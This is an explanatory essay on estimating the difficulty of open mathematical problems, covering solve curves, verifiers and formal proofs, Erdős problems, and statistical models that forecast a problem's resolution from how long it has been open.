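# Estimating the difficulty of problems that no one has yet solved

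## Decide what "difficult" means and for whom

An open problem is a precisely stated problem with no known solution. Estimating its difficulty means predicting how much work a solution will take. The only evidence comes from proxies, which are observable facts that stand in for a direct measure of difficulty. They include how long the problem has been open, who has tried and failed to solve it, what prize is offered, what specialists guess, and which special cases have been solved. Mathematics has the best records because mathematicians write down their open problems, date them and return to them. In software security, the counterpart of an open problem is a flaw that nobody has yet found in a program.

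A foundation that pays for work on an open problem must decide how many years to fund before it stops. Cryptographers, by contrast, need assurance that no attacker will be able to afford to solve a problem such as factoring a very large integer. Evaluators of AI systems need to estimate difficulty because they are running out of tasks that experts can do, and harder tests have to draw on problems that few people, or none, have ever finished. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, warns in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours of human work are unreliable with its current tasks, and it described the task suite as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report*.

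### How people grade problems that have solutions

The usual measure of difficulty is how long a person takes. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined these data and found typically about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

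Difficulty can also be measured by the share of solvers who succeed. In a 500-question test of reasoning over documents, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) classed 23.8% of questions as universally easy, because more than nine in ten AI models answered them correctly, and 8.4% as universally hard, because fewer than one in ten did. Item-response theory, the statistical method behind many school examinations, refines this measure by using a table of right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each respondent.

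Neither method works on an open problem. There is no successful attempt to time, and the share of people who have succeeded is zero whether two people tried the problem over a weekend or a whole field has worked on it for a century. Item-response theory does not help, because if everybody fails a question, any sufficiently high difficulty fits the data equally well. METR's average also leaves out failed attempts, which matters little when most people succeed, but an open problem has only failed attempts.

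### The solve curve

A definition that works for both kinds of problem starts from chances instead of completed solutions. Choose a solver, which may be a person, a research community or an AI system. Choose what will count as a solution. Let B be a budget of effort in working hours, dollars or any other unit, and let F(B) be the probability that this solver has a solution by the time it has spent B. F is the solve curve. It never falls as the budget grows, and it need not reach 100%. The difficulty of the problem for that solver is the budget at which the curve reaches one half:

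D = the smallest B for which F(B) ≥ 50%.

If the curve levels off below 50%, no budget is enough and D is infinite. This happens when the problem has no solution in the form requested, and can happen when a solver keeps returning to the same failed idea.

The 50% mark is a common convention. METR uses it for AI systems, and the research institute Epoch AI asked mathematicians almost the same question for its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems. For a human community, F is a forecast, because nobody can rerun the history of a conjecture to see how often it is solved. An AI system can start afresh many times, so researchers can measure part of the curve.

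Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, measured such a curve for language models on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, plotting the share resolved against the money spent on each conjecture. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% with a cap of $50 per conjecture, and the models' curves rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. If that trend continued, which is a large assumption, Opus 4.8 would resolve half of the set at about $5,000 per conjecture. Some conjectures take only a few dollars to resolve and others may never be resolved, so this figure describes the set as a whole and doesn't measure the difficulty of any one conjecture.

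### Two solvers, two rankings

A problem's difficulty depends on the solver as well as the problem. Suppose problem P asks for a rare formula among billions of candidates, and problem Q asks for a proof that needs a new theory. The table gives hypothetical solve curves for an AI system and a mathematician, with the budget in dollars so that the two solvers can be compared.

| Solver and problem | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
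|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system on P | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| AI system on Q | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Mathematician on P | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Mathematician on Q | 2% | 15% | 50% | 80% |

The two solvers' curves cross on Q. With $10,000, the AI system has a 20% chance of solving it and the mathematician 15%; with $100,000, the AI system has a 35% chance and the mathematician 50%. If we measure difficulty by the budget needed for a 50% chance, the two solvers rank P and Q in opposite orders. P is 100 times easier than Q for the AI system ($10,000 against $1 million), while Q is ten times easier than P for the mathematician ($100,000 against $1 million). Both rankings are correct, so "Q is harder than P" is meaningful only when the solver is specified.

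Real performance curves cross in the same way. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) ran AI agents on 26 long engineering tasks under time limits that doubled from 1/128 of the full allowance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 when time was short, but Fable led by 54.6% to 44.2% at the full limit. These scores measure the quality of the work, so they are related to F but are not F itself. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that in programming contests lasting days, AI agents improved quickly and then levelled off, while the ten best human contestants kept improving and eventually passed them.

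Even for a single solver, which problems are hardest can depend on how much time it has. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested one AI agent's ability to write training data on three suites of tasks. The agent scored 0.31, 0.06 and 0.18 on the three suites with 45 minutes per task, and 0.56, 0.44 and 0.62 with 180 minutes. Judged by score, the easiest suite was the first at 45 minutes and the third at 180.

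People and machines can also get similar overall scores while answering different questions correctly. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, humans and AI agents had similar overall accuracy on document questions, but their agreement about which questions they got right was only 0.06 to 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between pairs of similarly capable models was about 0.4 to 0.6.

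A usable estimate of difficulty specifies the solver, such as "one specialist in this subfield, working full time, with the current literature", because "human experts" is too vague. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) compared AI agents with human teams in a hacking competition, and its estimate of the AI systems' level depended on what percentage of top teams it counted as experts. The solver's knowledge of the task's context matters as well as skill. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, noted that the professionals it hired had much less context than an ordinary employee would, which may have lengthened their times.

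### Significance and length are different quantities

Significance is how much a solution would matter to other people. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* rates it separately from difficulty by giving each problem a notability tier. Other scales combine the two. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems graded on three levels. Level 1 problems can probably be solved with known techniques or near-term capabilities, Level 2 problems need significant new insight, and Level 3 problems are those whose solutions would be major breakthroughs. Because the first two levels describe difficulty and the third describes significance, an extremely hard problem that interests few people has no obvious place on the scale.

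The Jacobian conjecture is a good case for seeing how far these quantities can separate. It concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of space to another point by formulas made of sums and products. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches space near each point. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put into its current form in 1939, held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map must undo the first. Stephen Smale included it in his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the coming century. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, posted a map in three dimensions that refutes it:

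u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A patient reader can check by hand that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. It remains to check that the Jacobian determinant is constant. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that it equals −2 everywhere. Their entry is dated the day of the announcement.

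A problem that had stood for 87 years has a three-line solution, which took less than a day to check. The solution's significance is in dispute. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg thought a single counterexample mattered much less than a proof of the conjecture would have (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, 2026). Length can also make a problem seem harder than it is. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could split them up.

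### Finding an answer and checking one

Wang and colleagues use the term "generator-verifier gap" for the difference between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking it. One of their problems is to find three Latin squares of order 10, ten-by-ten grids in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Any two of the three must be orthogonal, meaning that when one is laid over the other, each of the 100 possible ordered pairs of symbols appears exactly once. A computer can check a proposed trio in a moment by inspecting 60 rows and columns and 300 overlaid cells, but no one knows whether such a trio exists.

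This gap lets us test a solver on a question whose answer nobody knows. The test needs a verifier, which is a program or proof checker that decides whether a proposed solution is correct.

A verifier of the Latin-square type checks an object that the solver presents. It takes little compute, but it cannot show that no solution exists, because rejecting a million bad trios does not rule out a good one. Some verifiers also accept strong evidence in place of proof. HorizonMath accepts a formula for an unknown constant if it matches the numerical value to 20 decimal places, or to as many as are available when there are fewer, and Wang and colleagues treat such a formula as a conjecture until someone proves it. The larger limitation, as Adamczewski points out, is that most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to check.

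For those problems the alternative is a formal proof. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and arguments so exactly that a small core program, the kernel, can check every step. In *OEIS Open* the AI system submits a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation, so it can succeed even if the conjecture is false. A separate, isolated machine compiles the submission. A checker then confirms that the submission proves the original statement rather than a similar one, that it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and that the whole proof passes a second check by the kernel. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao observes that the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence.

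Machine-checked proofs still require some trust in the kernel, the checker, the isolation of the machines, and the person or program that translated the conjecture into Lean. When Adamczewski ran Claude Opus 4.8's submissions through a second checker, the number of solved conjectures fell from 147 to 144. The second checker rejected submissions for five conjectures with defective Lean statements and accepted two proofs for which the first checker had run out of computing resources.

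Requiring a formal proof also changes what the solver has to do. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician on the editorial board of Epoch AI's open-problems collection, writes that in many areas formalising an argument is much harder than finding an intuitive path that seems to work. A solver may have the right idea and still fail because Lean's library lacks a standard theorem that the idea depends on. One problem therefore has at least two solve curves, one for an argument that convinces specialists and one for a proof verified in Lean, and they can give very different difficulties.

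### Terms for incomplete records

Most data on open problems are records of things that have not happened yet, and three statistical terms help in interpreting them.

A censored observation is a waiting time or cost known only to exceed some value. GPT-6 Astra reached a $300 limit without a proof on 66 of the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Adamczewski and Bloom. For each of those attempts, we know only that a solution would have cost more than $300, not how much more. Recording the cost as $300 would make the problems look easier than they are, and discarding the 66 attempts would be worse.

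The hazard rate is the chance that a still-open problem is solved in the next unit of time or effort. If a list holds 100 open problems in January and mathematicians solve four of them by December, the hazard rate is about 4% a year. For a problem with a constant hazard rate h, the solve curve over t years is F(t) = 1 − (1 − h)^t, and at 4% it reaches one half after about 17 years. Assuming a constant rate is convenient but often wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this assumption to AI agents and later concluded that their hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that the decline may come from averaging across tasks, because the easy tasks drop out first and the hard ones that remain lower the average, even if the hazard on each task never changes.

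The solve rate is the probability that one attempt by a given solver with a given budget succeeds, or the height of the solve curve at a single point. An agent that succeeds in three of six runs on a task has an estimated solve rate of 50%. An average over many tasks can hide very different rates. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% predicted by a model that treated runs as independent and used human time as the only measure of a task's difficulty. A second failure by the same system on the same problem is therefore weaker evidence than the first.

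## Check that the problem is open, solvable and correctly stated

The solve curve describes problems that are still open, have a solution, and are worded as their author intended. Many entries in lists of open problems fail one of these conditions, which distorts estimates of their difficulty. A problem whose solution has been forgotten looks harder than it is, and an impossible problem looks like a very hard but solvable one. A wrongly worded problem may be trivial or impossible.

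### Look for a forgotten solution

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom collects them in an online database that marks each as open or solved. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 there that he and a friend had obtained from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that, within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

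Problem 333 asks whether, for every sparse set A of whole numbers, there is a set B with far fewer than √N members up to N such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B. Sparse means that A's share of the numbers up to N shrinks to zero as N grows. Erdős and Newman had proved in *Bases for Sets of Integers* (1977) that for most sets of n numbers up to N, B needs at least n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller. If n is about N^0.6, the set is sparse because N^0.6 is a vanishing fraction of N, but for large N the smaller bound is √N/2, so B cannot be as small as the question requires. Joining sets of this kind at widely spaced values of N gives one infinite sparse set A for which no suitable B exists, so the answer is no.

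Erdős and Ronald Graham published the question in 1980, but a theorem published in 1977 already answered it. The theorem is about finite sets, while the question is about an infinite set, and the 1977 paper explains how to get from one to the other only by mentioning a "familiar process of condensation". A search for the wording of the question would probably have missed the paper.

A Google DeepMind team had found the 1977 paper earlier that December. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe running an AI research agent on all 700 problems then marked open in Bloom's database. They explain that "open" there means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and did not find one. The agent correctly answered 13 problems as intended, but eight of these already had solutions in the literature.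 The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team kept searching the literature, which they found harder than checking the proofs.

Solutions can appear in unexpected places. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. A search should therefore cover more general theorems, finite versions of infinite questions, competition archives and papers older than the problem. AI systems are useful for this. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems in the database.

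A literature search can't prove that a problem is unsolved, so Feng and colleagues call their count of new results an upper bound. Epoch AI also warns that an existing result may solve most of a problem, although this is less likely for famous problems. When one does, the estimate should cover only the remaining step.

### Ask whether a solution can exist

Epoch AI collected rough guesses about each problem in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, added them up, and concluded that very likely at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, have no solution in the form requested. In a set of 50, that is between five and 20 problems. Its target for each individual problem was stricter, since the contributing mathematician was supposed to think the problem at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated. Epoch AI reports that contributors were often very unsure when they gave a probability between 50% and 80%,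 so these figures are rough.

As with the Latin squares, a program that tests answers to these problems can confirm a success but not an impossibility. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could check a proposed counterexample, at least one of moderate size. But if the conjecture is true, no counterexample exists, and even a thousand failed searches would not measure the searchers' ability. Epoch AI leaves out problems like this, where mathematicians broadly agree that the object does not exist. It keeps those on which opinion is divided, including one that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions.

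A solution can also exist but be too large to check. One problem was to find a counterexample to the conjecture that stretched Littlewood–Richardson polynomials never have a negative coefficient. The problem's contributor expects the conjecture to be false. The answer had to consist of three lists of whole numbers, each with at most seven entries adding up to at most 30. Epoch AI withdrew the problem in September 2026 because it was no longer confident enough that such a small counterexample exists (*A Negative Coefficient in a Stretched Littlewood–Richardson Polynomial*). Anyone estimating the difficulty of such a task needs the probability that a small counterexample exists, which may be much lower than the probability that the conjecture is false.

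Formal proof removes much of this trouble, because a solver can prove the negation instead. Adamczewski and Bloom report that, across all their runs on *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures, two of them by disproof. One of the two was problem 74, about infinite graphs that Erdős and two colleagues suspected to exist.

The remaining risk is that a statement is independent of the axioms, meaning that neither it nor its negation follows from them. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that is independent of ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics. Another possible example is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, but Adamczewski and Bloom say that it may depend on axioms beyond ZFC. No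 amount of work could then settle whether each of the three values is correct. Adamczewski gives the same warning about the integer-sequence conjectures in *OEIS Open*, though independence is probably rarer there than in questions about infinite sets.

### Check what the statement asks

DeepMind's agent gave 63 technically correct answers to Erdős problems, but 50 of them addressed a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these 50 to technical terms with more than one valid meaning, which the agent had to interpret because they had not given it the database's conventions. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left something out. Erdős misstated problem 75 in a 1995 paper but stated it correctly in two others, so it is worth comparing every place where an author poses a question.

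An ambiguous question can contain several problems of very different difficulty. Part of problem 741 depends on what "density" means. Adamczewski and Bloom note that an AI agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under a second, while a third remains open. When a problem in their own collection allowed several readings, Bloom chose the one closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest. No such choice had been made for problem 124, which Erdős had asked in two versions. An AI system solved the easier one in 2025, and a commenter in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive put it at the level of a mathematical competition. The solution did not appear to resolve the harder version.

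Translating problems into Lean introduces further errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public library of 7,559 formal statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures, whose maintainers and contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful statements. It sorts the causes into three levels: mistranslation of a clear statement, details missing from the original, and errors in the original itself. Problem 978 is an example of missing details. It asked whether the values of a polynomial avoid certain repeated factors infinitely often, and several attempts to formalize it revealed that it needed extra conditions.

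Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A formula that looks right on the page can therefore mean something else in Lean. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problem statements from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of these the software could certify a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem or contradictory assumptions. These counts include copies of the same problems, so they do not give an error rate. Contradictory assumptions lower a problem's apparent difficulty, because anything follows from a contradiction, while a counterexample raises it, because the theorem cannot be proved.

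One way to catch a misstated problem is to prove easy consequences of its formal statement before anyone attempts the full problem. If a known special case comes out false, a definition is wrong. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* also run automated provers across the library, and the proofs and disproofs they inspect mostly reveal faulty statements. A surprisingly quick solution is therefore a reason to check the problem's statement before lowering the estimate of its difficulty.

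### Test the verifier

On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was to write an algorithm that decides whether a knot's unknotting number is one. The unknotting number is the smallest number of times one strand must pass through another to turn the knot into a plain loop. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, and the contributor's write-up for Epoch AI, *Find an algorithm to determine if a knot has unknotting number one*, treats either answer as plausible.

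The verifier could not test an algorithm on every knot, so it ran the program on 300 hidden diagrams with known unknotting numbers and required 300 correct answers within an hour. Epoch AI's *Deciding Unknotting Number One* acknowledges that a patchwork of ad hoc methods might pass. A correct algorithm could also fail if it averaged more than 12 seconds per diagram.

The other problem was to construct a certain kind of algebraic surface with more than seven singular points, where the surface is not smooth. Epoch AI's *Surface with a High Number of Singularities* shows that a solver had to build the surface by one of three prescribed methods. A mathematician who built a correct surface by a fourth method could not have submitted it. Epoch AI had already reported in June that the verifier could not yet handle one of the three methods.

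Epoch AI tests its verifiers on warm-up problems, which are solved variants of the open problems. This catches simple bugs, but it covers only the forms of answer that people have already thought of. It makes sense to test the verifiers on wrong answers too, especially nearly correct ones. Lean's own software can also have bugs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe one, since fixed, that let a proof command report success when the theorem had not been properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it.

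### Update after repeated failure

Some doubt survives all these checks. Let p be the probability that a problem is solvable as posed, and let s be the solve rate if it is. An unsolvable problem defeats every attempt. A solvable one defeats n independent attempts with probability (1 − s)^n. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the problem is solvable after n failures is

p(1 − s)^n / [p(1 − s)^n + (1 − p)].

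Suppose the share of solvable problems, p, is 80%, Epoch AI's target, and the chance that one attempt solves a solvable problem, s, is 30%. Out of 1,000 problems, 800 are solvable, and about 134 of those would still be unsolved after five attempts (800 × 0.7^5). All 200 unsolvable problems would also remain, so about 40% of the roughly 334 unsolved problems would be solvable.

| Failures so far | Probability that the problem is solvable | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
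|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 24% |
| 1 | 74% | 22% |
| 2 | 66% | 20% |
| 3 | 58% | 17% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% |

The solve curve cannot rise above the probability that a solution exists. After five failures that probability is 40%, so the difficulty, defined as the budget for a 50% chance of success, is infinite. Yet two more attempts would probably succeed if the problem is solvable. It is more informative to report both the probability that the problem is solvable and its difficulty if it is.

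The calculation also treats the 30% solve rate as known, which it rarely is. Suppose the problem has a 40% chance of being moderate, with a solve rate of 30%, a 40% chance of being hard, with a solve rate of 3%, and a 20% chance of being unsolvable. After five failures, these probabilities become about 11%, 56% and 33%. The failures make both "hard" and "unsolvable" more likely but barely distinguish between them, because each failure multiplies the odds of hard against unsolvable by 0.97.

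If five runs of the same AI system were certain to have the same outcome, five failures would count as only one, and the probability that the problem is solvable would fall only to 74% in the simpler calculation. Failure by one solver at one budget can also be weak evidence about how other solvers or budgets would fare. GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 conjectures in the *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark run, and by 29 October 2026 people or AI systems had solved 15 of them, according to the tally for Adamczewski and Bloom's collection.

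Distinguishing a hard problem from an impossible one requires evidence beyond failed attempts. This evidence can come from an argument that a solution should exist, progress on proving the negation, or rechecking the wording. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes formalizing statistical learning theory in Lean, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of AI review. The AI agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites of the proofs, until a person constructed counterexamples to the statements.

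## Estimate from the years a problem has been open

For many open problems, age is the only number anyone has recorded. Forecasting from age requires an assumption about how the hazard rate changes over time. In the calculations below, the solver is the whole community of mathematicians and the budget is calendar time. A problem's difficulty is therefore the number of further years that gives a 50% chance of a solution.

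### If the hazard rate is constant

Let h be the hazard rate per year. If h never changes, the chance that a problem is still open after t years is

S(t) = e^(−ht).

The survival function S is 100% minus the solve curve. It falls to one half after ln 2/h years, or about 0.69/h, which is the problem's half-life. If h is 1% a year, the half-life is 69 years and the average wait is 100 years. The average is longer because a few problems stay open for centuries.

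Under this assumption, a problem's age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to stay open. A problem that has been open for 200 years and one posed this morning both have a half-life of 69 more years. That would be reasonable if every problem had the same known hazard rate, but the rates differ and nobody knows them in advance.

### Why the average hazard falls with age

Suppose mathematicians pose 100 problems in the same year. Fifty are easy, with a 10% chance of being solved in each year they remain open, and fifty are hard, with a 1% chance.

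| Years since posed | Easy problems still open | Hard problems still open | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 17 | 45 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 6 | 41 | 2.2% |
| 50 | fewer than 1 | 30 | 1.1% |

The average hazard falls by four-fifths in 50 years because the easy problems leave the list first, just as easy tasks do in the data on AI agents. No single problem has become harder. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) traces this effect to work by Proschan in 1963. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, applies the same reasoning to a single item whose hazard rate is constant but unknown. Each year of survival is evidence against high rates, so the expected rate falls even though the true rate stays constant.

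Real problems vary continuously, and the gamma distribution is a convenient model of that variation. It has a shape k and a rate θ, and gives a hazard rate h the probability density

f(h) = θ^k h^(k−1) e^(−θh) / Γ(k),

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Averaging e^(−ht) over all values of h gives the survival function of the mixture:

S(t) = (θ/(θ + t))^k.

The integral is simple because multiplying the density by e^(−ht) only changes θ to θ + t in the exponential. For the same reason, the problems still open after t years have a gamma distribution of hazards with the same k and with θ + t in place of θ. The mean of a gamma distribution is its shape divided by its rate, so the expected hazard at age t is

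k/(θ + t).

With k = 1 and θ = 100 years, the expected hazard is 1% a year for a new problem, 0.5% after a century and 0.25% after three centuries. A larger k describes problems that resemble one another more closely. With k = 10 and θ = 1,000 the hazard also starts at 1%, but after a century it has fallen only to 0.91%.

### The rule of succession

The chance that a problem open for T years is solved in the next n years is 1 − S(T + n)/S(T). In the gamma model with k = 1, this equals n/(θ + T + n). A forecaster who has no idea how long such problems usually take can let θ shrink to zero, which leaves

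chance of a solution in the next n years = n/(T + n).

If a problem has been open for 50 years, the chance of a solution in the next ten years is 10/60, or about 17%. The chance reaches one half over a period as long as the problem has already been open, so the estimated difficulty is another 50 years.

This is a continuous form of Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace assumed that every success probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, and showed that after T failed trials the chance of success on the next is 1/(T + 2). If each year is a trial, the chance of at least one success in the next n years is n/(T + n + 1), or 16.4% in the example. If each decade is a trial, the chance is 1/7, or 14.3%. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) removed this dependence on the choice of unit by dividing time into ever shorter trials, which gives n/(T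 + n) in the limit.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula from a different argument. If someone sees something at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 50% chance that the moment falls in the first half, so that the thing will last at least as long as it already has. Ord reports that Gott tested the method on 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% intervals. But the intervals are very wide. For a problem open for 50 years, the 95% interval runs from about 15 more months to 1,950 more years.

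Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objects that age alone cannot justify such forecasts. Knowing that something has lasted T years rules out lifetimes shorter than T, but the probabilities of longer lifetimes still depend on what the forecaster already knew. Gott's rule would give a woman on her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. The rule is sound only when the forecaster has no prior knowledge of a typical timescale.

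The moment of observation may not be random either. In *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019), the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan discuss the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Lipton heard of it within months of its precise statement in 1971. If he had applied the rule then, he would have been almost certain that the problem would be solved within a few decades.

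This optimism about young problems is the rule's worst practical fault. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, points out that Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives a new project a 50% chance of success in its first year and 91% within ten. His remedy, which he devised for forecasting artificial general intelligence, is to choose a lower first-year probability, 1/N. The chance of success in the next year, after T years of failure, is then

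1/(N + T/v),

where v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. This is the gamma formula again, with k = v and θ = vN. Davidson prefers a v between 0.5 and 1. With v = 1, a new problem has a 50% chance of being solved within about N years, so a forecaster can set N to the median wait for similar problems.

The table compares the chance of a solution in the next ten years under three assumptions.

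| Years open | Constant hazard of 1% | Gamma mixture, k = 1, θ = 100 | n/(T + n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 67% |
| 20 | 10% | 8% | 33% |
| 50 | 10% | 6% | 17% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 300 | 10% | 2% | 3% |

For a problem that has been open for five years, the choice of assumption changes the estimate sevenfold. After three centuries, the two forecasts that use age nearly agree, because the long record of failure outweighs the forecaster's initial beliefs. The constant-hazard forecast then differs from both.

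### What the records of conjectures show

In December 2010, the science writers Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland made an early attempt in *New Scientist* to use real data on how long problems stay open. They plotted the times taken to solve 18 mathematical problems and, from the plot, estimated a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. Nobody did, but one miss on a 50% forecast is not evidence against the method.

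A better reason for doubt is that they used only solved problems, which can make the average wait seem much too short. For example, *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists four conjectures that mathematicians proved between 1962 and 1973, after waits of 60, 78, 8 and 24 years. The average is 42.5 years. Suppose that four similar conjectures are still open after 100 years each. For a constant hazard, the standard estimate is the number of solutions divided by the total years that all the problems were open. That is 4/570, or 0.7% a year, which gives an average wait of 142.5 years.

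Hisano and Sornette (2012) included open problems in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. They began with about 160 conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found usable dates for 144, of which 60 were solved and 84 were open in January 2012.

They also corrected for growth in the number of conjectures. In their data, the number posed each year rose by about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population. A steady 2% means that mathematicians pose about seven times as many conjectures in a given year as they did a century earlier. Long waits are therefore rare among solved conjectures partly because few conjectures are old enough to have had them. If a is the growth rate and f(τ) is the true distribution of waiting times τ, the distribution among solved conjectures is proportional to

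e^(−aτ) f(τ).

Suppose each open problem has a 1% chance of being solved in any year, and the number of new problems posed grows by 2% a year. Observed waits then become about 3% less common with each additional year of length. Their average is about 33 years, a third of the true average of 100 years.

Hisano and Sornette then simulated lists of conjectures using four families of waiting-time distribution and compared them with the real list. A constant 1% chance of proof each year fitted about as well as any alternative. They chose it because it was the simplest, but stressed that the data could not distinguish between the four families. The revised version, which appeared in a journal in 2013, had the more cautious title *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*.

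Their own forecast for P versus NP was a 41% chance of a solution by 2024. They do not show the calculation, but a constant hazard of 1% a year gives exactly this figure for the 53 years from 1971 to 2024. By 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years. A forecaster in 2012 needed the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years, which at 1% a year was only about 11%.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for waiting times when some are censored. At each age at which a problem was solved, the method multiplies the estimated fraction still open by the share of problems that reached that age and stayed open. Suppose that of five conjectures, two were solved after 10 and 40 years and three are still open at ages 25, 60 and 90. At 10 years, four of the five stay open, so the estimate is 80%. The conjecture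 aged 25 then leaves the calculation, because nobody knows what will happen to it later. At 40 years, two of the remaining three stay open, so the estimate falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%.

AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits these data closely. This means an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year, compared with Hisano and Sornette's estimate of 1%. The two studies are not independent, since both drew on Wikipedia.

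Neither result shows that age is uninformative. Most famous conjectures resisted early attempts, so these lists leave out many of the easy problems that, once solved, would lower the average hazard of those remaining. A few solved conjectures also took far longer than Hisano and Sornette's curve predicts. Lipton and Regan mention Fermat's Last Theorem and the honeycomb conjecture. A mixture of easy and hard problems would produce such long delays, but Hisano and Sornette suggest that uneven population growth may explain them instead.

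*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, lists 206 conjectures that were open in late 2022 and the year each was posed. Sempere used the rule to simulate how many would be solved. The table compares his 90% intervals with the average numbers that the two constant hazards imply.

| Years from late 2022 | Laplace's rule, 90% interval | Constant 1% | Constant 0.6% |
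|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 to 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 to 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 23 to 40 | 20 | 12 |

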